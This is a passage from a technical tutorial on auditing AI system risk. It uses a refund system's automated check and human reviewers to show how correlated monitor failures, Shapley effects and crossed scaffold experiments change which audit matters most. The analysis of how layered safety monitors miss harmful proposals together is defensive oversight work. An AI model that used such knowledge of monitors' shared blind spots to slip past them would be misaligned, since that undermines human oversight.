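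The reviewers missed 60 of the 100 cases that got past the check, so H in the formula is about 60% for this set of cases, whatever the reason for the joint misses. The reason matters when choosing a repair. Switching the check to a different base model could remove errors that come from the old one, but it would help less with forgeries that nearly everyone finds convincing.

This test needs many misses by the check to estimate H precisely. With 100 misses, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%. If the check missed only one harmful proposal in a thousand, the auditor would need 100,000 harmful proposals to get the same precision. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. In such cases the auditor can't assume independence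 merely because the tests found no joint failures.

For similar components, engineers often describe common-cause failures with a *beta-factor model*. The factor β is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting all of them, and the model treats the remaining failures as independent. If each of two components fails with probability q, then:

Pr(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

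Suppose two similar filters each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful cases, and 35 cases get past both. If the filters were independent, we would expect only 10 to get past both. With q = 0.10, a β of 0.3 fits well, because 0.3 × 0.10 + (0.7 × 0.10)² = 0.0349. The auditor can then estimate the benefit of adding a third filter of the same kind. The chance that all three miss a case is 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 0.0303, so the third filter would reduce joint misses by only 13%, compared with 90% if the filters were independent.

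The model is crude because it treats every common cause as disabling all the components, so it can't describe a weakness that only two of the three filters share. It is also unsuitable for components as different as a filter and a human reviewer. For the refund system, it is simpler to measure H directly on the check's misses.

### The refund system with dependent estimates

Now suppose the refund system's reviewers start relying on written summaries of each proposal, generated by the same base model as the automated check. The average estimate of H, for harmful proposals that the check has missed, is still 0.20. The formula therefore stays the same, and so do the averages and standard deviations of all four rates. But uncertainty about how well the base model recognises a harmful refund now affects both F and H, whose estimates correlate at 0.71.

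An auditor will rarely have enough data to calculate such a correlation, but can ask an expert how learning more about one rate would change their estimate of the other. In this example, learning that reviewers miss 40% of the proposals instead of 20% would raise the estimate for the check from 10% to 20%. If the expert wouldn't change the estimate, the auditor could keep treating the two as independent.

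The covariance of F and H is their correlation times their standard deviations, 0.71 × 0.10 × 0.14, or about 0.01. The average of F × H is therefore 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, and the expected value of R rises from 5 to 200 × 0.03 + 1 = 7.

The variance grows much more. The average of F × H is now 1.5 times what it was. For lognormal rates, if dependence multiplies the mean of a product by 1.5, it multiplies the mean of the squared product by 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. The rest follows from the earlier figures:

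- With independent estimates, the mean square of the path's harm was 44 + 4² = 60.
- It is now 60 × 1.5⁴ = 303.75.
- Subtracting the square of the path's new mean, 6² = 36, leaves a variance of 267.75.
- The connector adds 4, so the variance of R is 271.75, compared with 48 before.

The standard deviation of R rises from 6.93 to about 16.5. A bad check now tends to come with bad reviewers, so the chance that R exceeds 15 roughly doubles, from 5% to 10%. The median harm through the reviewed path is still about 2 events per million tasks, so an auditor who looked only at the middle estimates would not notice the change.

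To simulate this, the auditor can draw H, halve it, and multiply by an independent lognormal factor with a mean of 1 and a squared ratio of one third to get F. F then has its original mean and spread, and the right correlation with H. P and D remain independent, so the auditor can draw them as before.

The lognormal approximation matters more here than it did with independent estimates. Capping F and H at 1 would have lowered the original variance only from 48 to about 45, but it lowers the new variance from 271.75 to about 190. The running example keeps the uncapped figure. Both the capped and uncapped figures are several times the original variance, and first-order and total indices no longer split the variance into separate contributions, because learning F now also gives information about H.

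## Dividing the uncertainty among dependent components

When the estimates of F and H depend on each other, first-order and total indices keep their meanings but no longer divide up the variance. The two indices can also rank the components differently. Shapley effects, which come from game theory, divide the variance into shares that add up to 100%, but they are less useful for choosing a particular audit.

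### What goes wrong with the usual indices

The table shows the indices for the refund system when the estimates of F and H are dependent and the variance of R is 271.75.

| Component | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| P, model | 3.3% | 22.4% |
| F, automated check | 62.3% | 27.9% |
| H, human reviewer | 53.8% | 17.3% |
| D, tool connector | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| **Sum** | **121%** | **69%** |

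With independent estimates, first-order indices can't add up to more than 100%, total indices can't add up to less, and no component's first-order index can exceed its total index. All three rules fail here. The second-ranked component also changes, from the reviewer by first-order index to the model by total index.

Suppose an audit of the check could find a miss rate of either 10% or 20%. The expected harm through the reviewed path would be twice as high after the worse finding if the estimates were independent, but three times as high if they were dependent. This is because the worse finding is also evidence that the shared base model is bad at recognising harmful refunds, which raises the estimate of H by half. The first-order index of F includes this information about H, and the first-order index of H includes what an audit of the reviewer would reveal about F, so the shared information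 counts twice.

The total index excludes shared information. Knowing H reduces F's squared ratio of standard deviation to mean from 1 to 0.33, and knowing F reduces H's from 0.5 to 0.18. The model's squared ratio stays at 0.25 whatever the auditor learns about the other components, so the model ranks above the reviewer.

The overlap is large. Learning F alone would remove 169.4 units of variance on average, and learning H alone would remove 146.3. Learning both would remove only 207, because either audit would remove the same 108.6 units. Removing a further 60.8 requires an audit of the check, and removing the other 37.6 requires an audit of the reviewer. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* illustrates a similar overlap for a linear model, using two overlapping circles. One traditional measure counts the overlap twice, and another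 doesn't count it at all.

Some statisticians have tried to extend the variance decomposition to dependent inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe two problems with this. Shares can be negative, so an input that matters can rank below one that has no effect and a share of zero. The method also requires restrictive conditions on the distribution, which even two correlated, normally distributed inputs don't meet.

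### How Shapley effects work

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among members who contribute unequally. The method treats the members as joining one at a time and credits each with the resulting rise in earnings. That rise depends on who has already joined, so the method averages each member's credit over every possible order of joining.

To divide the variance of R, the auditor treats the components as the members. The earnings of a set of components, u, are the variance that the auditor would expect to remove by learning all the rates in that set:

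V(u) = Var(E[R | all rates in u])

With d components, of which |u| are in the set, component i receives:

**φᵢ = Σ [ |u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d! ] × [ V(u with i added) − V(u) ]**

The sum covers every set u of components that doesn't contain component i, including the empty set. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of u come before i. Dividing φᵢ by Var(R) gives the component's *Shapley effect*.

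Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two members who always add the same amount get equal shares.
- A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Shapley effects also can't be negative, because learning another rate never reduces the variance that an auditor can expect to explain.

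When the estimates are independent, the rule splits each interaction equally among the components involved. The check gets its own 16 units, half of the 4 it shares with the model, half of the 8 it shares with the reviewer, and a third of the 2 that all three share. Its total is 22.7 of the 48 units, or 47.2%.

With dependent estimates, the auditor has to calculate V(u) for each set. This is easy for lognormal rates that are jointly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms together follow a multivariate bell curve. For the reviewed path:

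V(u) = m² × (exp(v) − 1)

Here m is the path's mean harm, 6 events per million tasks, and v is the variance of the conditional mean of the logarithm of the path's harm, given the rates in u. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The variance of each logarithm is ln(1 + squared ratio), which gives 0.2231 for P, 0.6931 for F and 0.4055 for H. The covariance of the logarithms of F and H is ln(1.5), also 0.4055, because dependence multiplies the mean of F × H by 1.5.
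2. For F alone, v is (0.6931 + 0.4055)² / 0.6931, or 1.741, so V is 36 × (exp(1.741) − 1), or about 169.4. For H alone, v is (0.4055 + 0.4055)² / 0.4055, or 1.622, and V is 146.3.
3. For F and H together, v is 0.6931 + 0.4055 + 2 × 0.4055, or 1.910, and V is 207.
4. P is independent of the others, so including it adds 0.2231 to v. This makes V equal to 9 for P alone, 220.7 for P and F, 191.8 for P and H, and 267.75 for all three.

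The auditor can then go through the six orders in which someone could learn the three rates, and record how much each one adds.

| Order | Added by P | Added by F | Added by H |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, F, H | 9.0 | 211.7 | 47.0 |
| P, H, F | 9.0 | 75.9 | 182.8 |
| F, P, H | 51.3 | 169.4 | 47.0 |
| F, H, P | 60.8 | 169.4 | 37.6 |
| H, P, F | 45.6 | 75.9 | 146.3 |
| H, F, P | 60.8 | 60.8 | 146.3 |
| **Average** | **39.4** | **127.2** | **101.2** |

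The connector adds 4 units wherever it comes in the order, because it is independent of the other components and its harm simply adds to theirs. Dividing the averages by 271.75 gives the Shapley effects:

| Component | Independent estimates | Dependent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| P, model | 16.0% | 14.5% |
| F, automated check | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| H, human reviewer | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| D, tool connector | 8.3% | 1.5% |

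The three components on the path rank in the same order in both versions. The connector still contributes 4 units, but its share falls sharply because the rest of the variance has grown.

### A formula for two correlated inputs

For a sum of two inputs that follow bell curves, there is no need to go through the orders. Let a and b be the inputs' standard deviations, each multiplied by its coefficient in the sum, and let ρ be the correlation between the inputs. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give these formulas for the first input, with the total variance s² = a² + 2ρab + b²:

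- First-order index: (a + ρb)² / s²
- Total index: a²(1 − ρ²) / s²
- Shapley effect: [a²(1 − ρ²/2) + ρab + b²ρ²/2] / s²

The auditor can use them for the logarithm of F × H, which is the sum of two such inputs. Their standard deviations are 0.833 and 0.637, and their correlation is 0.765. The first-order indices are 91% for F and 85% for H, the total indices are 15% and 9%, and the Shapley effects are 53% and 47%. With two inputs, the Shapley effect is always halfway between the first-order and total indices.

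With more inputs, the Shapley effect often lies between the first-order and total indices, as it does for every component of the refund system. But Iooss and Prieur found an exception. In the model Y = X₁ + X₂X₃, where the inputs are standard normal and X₁ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.7, X₃ has a first-order index of 24.5% and a total index of 25.5%, but a Shapley effect of 29.1%. So an auditor who has only the two indices can't assume the Shapley effect lies between them.

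The effect of a stronger correlation also depends on the model. For a sum of two normally distributed inputs, Owen and Prieur report that each share moves steadily towards 50% as the correlation strengthens. When they multiplied two lognormal factors, the share of the more uncertain factor generally rose at first, then fell quickly to 50% as the correlation became nearly perfect. It would be hard to guess the shares without calculating them.

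### Three objections to Shapley effects

A Shapley effect combines interaction and dependence in a single number. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) list this as a limitation in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, and the refund system illustrates it. The check's share is nearly the same in the versions with independent and dependent estimates (47.2% in one and 46.8% in the other). But auditing the check first doubles the value of auditing the reviewer when the estimates are independent, and cuts it to about a quarter when they are dependent.

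The auditor can partly deal with this by reporting the first-order and total indices next to the Shapley effect. If the first-order index is higher than the total index, as it is for the check (62.3% against 27.9%), the component must share information with others. A higher total index is harder to interpret, because it can come from interactions or from negative correlation. For the model it must come from interactions, since the model's rate is independent of the others. But if two inputs with equal standard deviations are added together and their correlation is −0.5, each has a first-order index of 25% and a total index of 75%, although they don't interact. Interaction and dependence can also offset each other, so similar indices don't rule them out.

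A second complaint is that a component can get credit without having any effect of its own. Suppose the output is X₁, and the model doesn't use X₂, but X₂ is correlated with X₁. Iooss and Prieur show that X₂ still gets a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 gives it 32%. This is known as "Shapley's joke", according to Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

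Whether this matters depends on what the shares are for. Suppose the refund system still runs an old check but ignores its results. R doesn't depend on how many harmful proposals the old check misses. But if the old check has the same base model as the current one, learning its miss rate would reduce the uncertainty about R, and auditing it might be the cheapest way to learn about the current check. Repairing the old check wouldn't change R. The total index can reveal such a component, because the index is zero if R doesn't depend on the component once the auditor knows the other rates.

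Weighting all orders equally is also only a convention. Herin and colleagues point out that many other weightings would give non-negative shares that add up to the total. They quote Shapley's description of his value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". Shapley's four conditions rule out the other weightings, but an auditor may have no reason to insist on all four.

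An auditor often also knows something about the order in which the audits can happen. If the reviewers are available this month but the company that makes the check won't give access until spring, orders that begin with the check are irrelevant. It would make more sense to calculate what each audit adds in an order that is possible. Shapley effects are more suitable when nobody has decided on an order, or when several teams need a neutral way to divide responsibility for the uncertainty.

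### Other ways to handle the shared part

The simplest alternative is to put the dependent components in one group. The check and the reviewer together are independent of the model and the connector, so the ordinary indices apply again. The group's first-order index is 76.2%, the model's is 3.3%, the connector's is 1.5%, and the other 19.0% comes from the interaction between the group and the model. But grouping can't show whether to audit the check or the reviewer, so it suits only cases where one audit could cover the whole group.

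Herin and colleagues propose *proportional marginal effects*, which also average each component's contribution over all orders, but weight the orders unequally. With two components, they divide the variance in proportion to the total indices. The method avoids Shapley's joke, because a component with a total index of zero gets nothing. In the refund system, the shares are 49.7% for the check, 31.6% for the reviewer, 17.2% for the model and 1.5% for the connector. These differ from the Shapley effects by a few percentage points, but the ranking is the same, so the choice of convention is less worrying here. If two components are nearly interchangeable, however, both total indices are close to zero, and small errors in them could move a large share from one component to the other.

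A third approach is to calculate separate indices with and without the shared part. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) explains a version developed by Mara and others, in which the analyst rewrites the dependent inputs as independent ones, in a chosen order. Putting an input first gives its "full" index, which includes everything it shares with the others, and putting it last gives its "independent" index, which includes only what the others can't explain.

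For the check, the full first-order index is 62.3% and the full total index is 92.2%. Without the shared part, they are 4.4% and 27.9%. The gap between 62.3% and 4.4% shows that auditing the check would be valuable mainly for what it reveals about the shared base model, or for its interactions with that information. But four numbers per component are hard to turn into a ranking, and *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* describes the approach as difficult to use in practice.

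The auditor could also list the shared cause as a separate item. Suppose the quality of the refund system's shared base model accounts for all the uncertainty about H and part of the uncertainty about F. The auditor can then replace F and H with two independent items, the quality of the base model and whatever else is uncertain about the check. Their first-order indices are 53.8% and 4.4%. The model that proposes refunds has 3.3%, the connector has 1.5%, and interactions account for the other 37.0%. Listing the cause separately is probably the best option if the auditor can identify it and test it directly, because it shows what the audit should examine.

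The new item should replace the dependent ones, though. If the auditor added the base model but kept F and H, the base model and the reviewer would each get a Shapley effect of 21.7%. Owen and Prieur prove that two inputs get equal shares if each completely determines the other. The check's share would fall from 46.8% to 39.3%, even though the system had not changed.

A shared cause can also look trivial when its effects are scored alongside it. Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, modelled a river's highest water level over two periods. The flows in both periods depended on the same two uncertain parameters. In the version where the parameters were more uncertain, each parameter had a Shapley effect of only about 0.9%, while each flow had more than 20%. The parameters affect the water level only through the flows, so once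 both flows are known, the parameters add no information about it.

### Dependence can make audits substitutes

The first-order indices of the check and the reviewer add up to 116% of the variance, but auditing both would remove only 76.2%. Auditing the check removes 62.3%, and then auditing the reviewer removes only another 13.8%. The two audits are therefore substitutes, whereas they were complements when the estimates were independent.

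Because the rates multiply, knowing one makes it more useful to know the other. But when the estimates are dependent, the first audit also reveals part of what the second would find. The audits are substitutes only if this overlap lowers the second audit's value by more than the multiplication raises it, so they might still be complements when the correlation is weak.

This changes the choice of the second audit. The table shows the percentage of R's original variance that each remaining audit would remove after a perfect audit of the check.

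| Second audit | Independent estimates | Dependent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| P, model | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| H, human reviewer | 33.3% | 13.8% |
| D, tool connector | 8.3% | 1.5% |

With dependent estimates, the best pair to audit is the check and the model, which together remove 81.2%. Choosing the top two components by first-order index or Shapley effect would give the check and the reviewer instead. The total indices give the right pair here, but they aren't designed for this and won't always do so. Calculating the group index for each pair of audits the team could do is safer.

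Substitutes can help when an auditor can't access a component. If the company that makes the check refuses an audit, a perfect audit of the reviewer would still remove 53.8% of the variance. But that figure relies heavily on the assumed dependence. If the estimates are in fact independent, the same audit would remove only 16.7%, and the auditor would learn nothing about the check. An expert's guess at the correlation is therefore weak grounds for leaving a component unaudited. A small test of the check could show whether its miss rate is close to what the audit of the reviewer suggested.

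### The cost of calculating Shapley effects

Four components have only 16 possible sets and 24 orders. Twenty components have over a million sets and about 2.4 quintillion orders, so analysts usually sample orders at random. In each sampled order, every component gets credit for what it adds, and the credits still add up to the total.

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque give the cost of a standard simulation method:

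Number of calculations = Nᵥ + m(d − 1) × Nₒ × Nᵢ

Nᵥ is the number of calculations used to estimate the total variance, and m is the number of orders. For each set of components it examines, the method fixes the rates outside the set at Nₒ combinations of values and draws the rates in the set Nᵢ times for each combination. This estimates the variance that would remain if only the rates in the set were unknown, which leads to the same Shapley effects.

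When the orders are random, Iooss and Prieur follow a recommendation to set Nₒ to 1 and Nᵢ to 3, because the effort is better put into more orders. With 20 components, 10,000 orders and an Nᵥ of 10,000, this takes 580,000 calculations. An auditor could easily run a formula like the refund system's that many times. But such small samples don't also provide accurate first-order and total indices, which can help an auditor tell interaction from dependence. Going through every order with larger samples does provide them, but is practical only for a few components.

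If the system is slow to run, analysts can fit a quick approximation to a limited number of runs and use it for the calculations. When Iooss and Prieur tried this on a standard test function with three inputs, the approximation's predictive accuracy score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.78 with 50 runs to 0.98 with 200. AI systems may have abrupt cutoffs that are harder to approximate, so an auditor should check the approximation against some new runs before relying on it.

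Drawing values for the unknown rates that are consistent with the known ones is also difficult, and often easy in only one direction. An auditor can draw a quality for the base model and then a plausible miss rate for the check, but it's harder to start from a miss rate and draw the qualities that could have led to it. Hirono and Goda use a random walk through the possible values and correct for the error from stopping the walk early. They also use the same random numbers for neighbouring steps in an order, so chance differences between the steps largely cancel out.

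In the flood model and a model of a material's conductivity, reusing the random numbers reduced the variance of the estimates by about 60% to 78%. Without the correction, the flood model's two shared parameters had negative estimates, although Shapley effects can't be negative. But for the same amount of computation, the uncorrected estimates were about as accurate overall, and slightly more accurate in one of the two flood settings. The correction seems most worthwhile when an auditor cares about components with small shares.

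Rare failures need a different approach, because most simulated cases contain no failure. Monteiro and colleagues estimate Shapley effects for whether the output crosses a limit, using only a sample of cases in which it does. They compare the inputs' distribution in those cases with their ordinary distribution. If a group of inputs has a very different distribution when the system fails, that group explains much of whether it fails.

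They tested this on a linear model with 30 correlated inputs and a failure probability of about one in a thousand. With 5,000 failures and 100 random orders, the most accurate version took 1 hour and 26 minutes on a desktop computer and needed no further runs of the model. Collecting the 5,000 failures by ordinary random sampling would take about 5 million runs, but specialised sampling methods can reduce this.

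The method also provides error bounds, but they show only how far an estimate may be from its own long-run average. If the estimated distributions are biased, that average is wrong too. Monteiro and colleagues may have encountered this problem in a 10-input model of forest fires, using 5,400 failures and 200 orders. Three ways of estimating the distributions gave similar results but didn't reach the reference values, perhaps because all three had similar errors or because the sample of orders was unsuitable. An auditor using this method on an AI system should therefore test it first on a simple formula with known Shapley effects, such as the refund system's.

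## Estimating contributions from tests and failure logs

The shares for the refund system came from assumed distributions for four failure rates. For a real system, an auditor has to get those distributions mainly from experiments that swap components in and out, and from records of past failures. An auditor can learn a lot about individual components from either source, but neither directly measures the risk of the deployed system.

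### Crossed experiments

In the simplest experiment, the auditor changes one component, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results. But the effect may depend on the other components. For example, a stricter check might help an error-prone model but make no difference to a reliable one. A *crossed* experiment reveals such interactions by testing every version of one component with every version of the others.

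Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran a small experiment on τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. They paired each of three models with each of four *scaffolds*, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. Each pair attempted the same 15 retail tasks, and the table shows how many it completed.

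| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 | 9.3 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9.7 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 |
| **Mean** | 10.0 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

Changing only the scaffold took GPT-4o from 10 tasks to 6, a difference of 0.267 in its average score.

*Generalizability theory* is a method for splitting such scores into sources of variance. It comes from educational testing, where it can show how much of a pupil's mark depends on the pupil and how much on the examiner. For model m with scaffold a, the score is:

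**Xₘₐ = μ + uₘ + vₐ + eₘₐ**

Here μ is the overall mean, uₘ is the model's average distance from it, vₐ is the scaffold's average distance from it, and eₘₐ is whatever remains. The analyst treats each of the last three as a random draw and estimates its variance, called a *variance component*:

1. Square each scaffold's distance from the overall mean and add up the squares. Multiply by the number of models and divide by the number of scaffolds minus one. This "mean square" is 6.31 for scaffolds. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives 2.58 for models.
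2. Calculate a mean square for the remainders, which is 0.47 here.
3. Subtract 0.47 from the other two, because leftover variation also makes the averages differ. Then divide by the number of scores behind each average. This gives (6.31 − 0.47) / 3 = 1.94 for scaffolds and (2.58 − 0.47) / 4 = 0.53 for models.

The scaffold therefore accounts for 66% of the variance in these scores, the model for 18% and the remainder for 16%. The subtraction can produce a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) did for automated essay scoring.

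With only one run per combination, nobody can tell how much of the remainder is interaction and how much is chance. Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold under the same conditions and got 13 tasks instead of 11, a difference of 0.13 in the score. Half the squared difference between two identical runs estimates the variance due to chance. Using task counts, that estimate is 2, slightly more than the 1.94 assigned to scaffolds. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but the 66% could easily be far off.

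Repeated tests can also mislead. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked AI judges to score each answer three times, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the character because the service that passed on the requests was returning stored responses. An auditor who didn't notice would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

The percentages also depend on whether the analyst uses individual task results or averages. In the same data, Zhang and colleagues found that the scaffold explained only 2.9% of the variance in individual results and the model 0.8%. Individual results vary mostly because of luck and because some tasks are harder than others, and averaging over the same 15 tasks removes much of this variation.

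The variance components also indicate whether a ranking would survive a change of conditions. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models:

G = model variance / (model variance + remainder / number of scaffolds)

The scaffold's own variance doesn't appear, because a scaffold that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change their order. In the table, G is 0.53 for a ranking based on one scaffold and 0.82 for a ranking based on all four. These figures apply to other scaffolds with the same 15 tasks, not to different tasks.

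### A small average effect can hide a large interaction

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran a much larger crossed experiment on safety, testing six models on four benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and with three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 evaluations. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, the model 1.5% and the scaffold 0.5%.

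The "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls, raised the rate of unsafe answers from 24.1% for direct answers to 31.4%, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. With the other two scaffolds, the rates were 24.9% and 25.0%. An auditor who planned by these percentages of variance would ignore the scaffold, because its share is only about 0.5%. The share is small because each outcome is either safe or unsafe, so individual outcomes vary much more than the average rates do. The variance of the four rates is about 0.0009, while the variance of a single outcome with an average unsafe rate of 26% is about 0.19.

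The distortion is worse for rare harms. Suppose one configuration causes 1 harmful event per million tasks and another causes 10. In an experiment that splits tasks equally between them, this tenfold difference would explain about 0.0004% of the variance in individual outcomes. Auditors should therefore compare harm rates rather than the variance explained in individual outcomes.

Averaging over models hides even more of a scaffold's effect. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, an average rise of one point. In an analysis of these two models alone, the scaffold's average effect would move each score 0.5 points from the mean and the interaction between scaffold and model would move it 8.9 points, so the interaction would account for more than 300 times as much variance.

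In the full experiment, the scaffold's interactions with the benchmark, with the model and with both explained about 2.8% of the variation in total, more than five times what the scaffold explained on its own. The largest effect was for DeepSeek V3.2 on the truthfulness benchmark, where the safety rate varied by 47.5 points across scaffolds. An auditor therefore shouldn't drop a component because its average effect is small, just as a low first-order index doesn't justify dropping one when its total index is high.

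Some of the effect may come from the test itself. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing on the parts of a question. In a separate experiment, Gringras changed matched questions from multiple-choice to open-ended and found that scores on most benchmarks moved by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so this gap doesn't show that the models had become more or less safe. An auditor should read some of the raw exchanges before blaming a component for a change in scores.

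Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879) for a single safety score averaged over all the benchmarks and scaffolds. Only five models had complete data, too few to show whether the combined score is worthless or very good. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to deploy a model on such a score.

Interactions aren't always this important. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) switched five parts of a question-answering agent on and off in all 32 combinations. A formula that added up the parts' separate effects explained 87% of the variation in combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 75% for a formula that also included every pair. The second formula had 16 parameters to fit to 32 averages, so its interaction terms probably fitted noise. The result suggests that auditors can sometimes predict how an untested combination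 will perform, although it doesn't rule out interactions.

### Errors that more test cases can't remove

Many evaluations use an AI model as a judge, and the choice of judge can largely determine the result. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and scored one another's answers. Three different models came first, depending on which model was the judge.

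For the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, differences between questions had a variance of 1.53 and differences in the judges' leniency had a variance of 0.95. But the benchmark averages scores over 80 questions, which reduces the variance from questions to 0.02. If the same judge scores all 80, its leniency doesn't average out, so the 0.95 remains. For every model, differences in leniency accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the average score under the benchmark's usual settings.

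Zhu and colleagues suggest having the judges take turns so that each scores the same number of answers and their differences in leniency cancel out. With five scores per question, the top model differed from the whole panel's choice in 20% of repeated samples, compared with 51% for a single judge. Taking turns costs no more, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

Scaffolds can also cause errors that more test cases don't reduce. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, extended the generalizability coefficient to include the number of tasks:

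G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task) / tasks + σ²(model × scaffold) / scaffolds + σ²(rest) / (tasks × scaffolds)]

As the number of tasks grows, the second and fourth terms in the bracket shrink towards zero, but the third doesn't change. Only adding scaffolds can reduce the error that remains. Hardy and colleagues estimated that, across 22 agent benchmarks, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097.

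They also found that the benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, with coefficients of 0.935 to 0.994, while the coefficients for the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. This helps an auditor who wants to know how well the deployed combination performs on such tasks, but it is much harder to work out how much of that performance is due to the model.

The answer also depends on which versions the experiment includes. In *Natural Language Query to Configuration for Retrieval Agents*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested systems that look up documents to answer questions about company finances. Accuracy varied by 38% when they kept the smallest model and changed how the system found and combined documents, but by only 17% when they changed the model. However, the second comparison used just three models, none of which could look anything up.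 Weaker models or a better document search might have produced a different result.

Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case in their benchmark, where agents download and clean trade data. The standard scaffold made all the important decisions, so seven models submitted identical data and got identical scores. When the models had to make those decisions themselves, their scores ranged from 0 to 1. Changing the scaffold therefore raised the model's share of the variance from zero to a large value. A share measured in a laboratory setup may not apply to the deployed system, even if both use the same models.

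### Failure attribution

Operators also have records of failures. *Failure attribution* means identifying which component was responsible for a failure and at which step the decisive error occurred. People can do this by reading the records, but large systems produce too many to read by hand, so researchers are trying to automate it.

For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label the component and step responsible for each failure. They then tested whether AI tools could identify the same components and steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses an older benchmark, Who&When, which has 184 failures and records only each agent's output.

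| Test | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, without the components' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Liao and colleagues, systems designed by people | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Random guessing finds the correct component 12% of the time in the systems designed by people and 29% in the generated ones, so the tools are useful. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The best current models may do better, although three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method.

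These error rates would distort a ranking. Suppose one of two components causes 80% of failures, and a tool attributes a third of each component's failures to the other. The main cause will then appear to account for only 60%. An auditor can correct for this by having people label a sample of the failures and measuring how often the tool confuses each pair of components.

The test failures also differ from production incidents. They came from agents that answered a question wrongly or failed to fix a piece of software. The full records include prompts and tool activity that an operator may not keep. In the first two rows, the tools also had the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, their accuracy on full records fell to 59.1% for components and 26.1% for steps.

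### Does a failure have one responsible component?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation, although most benchmarks assume that only one is correct. Three experts independently labelled 289 runs and disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, if an agent searches the web when it could have written a program, one expert may call that the mistake while another considers it a reasonable choice. The paper also argues that AI tools score badly at diagnosing failures partly because benchmarks mark reasonable explanations as wrong.

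Chen's expert annotators initially agreed more about components (0.72) than about steps (0.64), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is encouraging for planning audits, which only requires knowing the component.

But agreement can come from a shared convention. Liao and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would have prevented the failure. They acknowledge that a failure may have several, and follow the benchmark in choosing the earliest. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later component if its job was to catch the mistake. In the refund system, these rules give very different results:

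| Rule | P, model | F, check | H, reviewer | D, connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest decisive error | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Blame the last safeguard that should have caught it | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Count every component that failed | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The first two rules assign no blame to the check, although it has the highest first-order index. The third rule gives the share of risk, so it is the one to use for estimating contributions. A developer who needs a single place to start debugging may still prefer one of the first two.

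Logs also omit harm that nobody noticed. In a million tasks, the refund system's model makes 200 harmful proposals on average. The check blocks 180, the reviewers catch 16, and 4 get past both. If nobody discovers those 4, the log contains 196 harmful proposals. The check then seems to have missed 16 of 196, or 8.2% instead of 10%, and the reviewers seem to have missed none. The auditor can reduce this error by following up a random sample of approved refunds. They also need to examine a sample of blocked proposals, because in a real log some of those may have been harmless.

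### Variation in scores is not uncertainty about risk

A crossed experiment measures how much results differ between configurations, but an auditor usually wants to know how uncertain the risk of one configuration is, and the two can be completely different.

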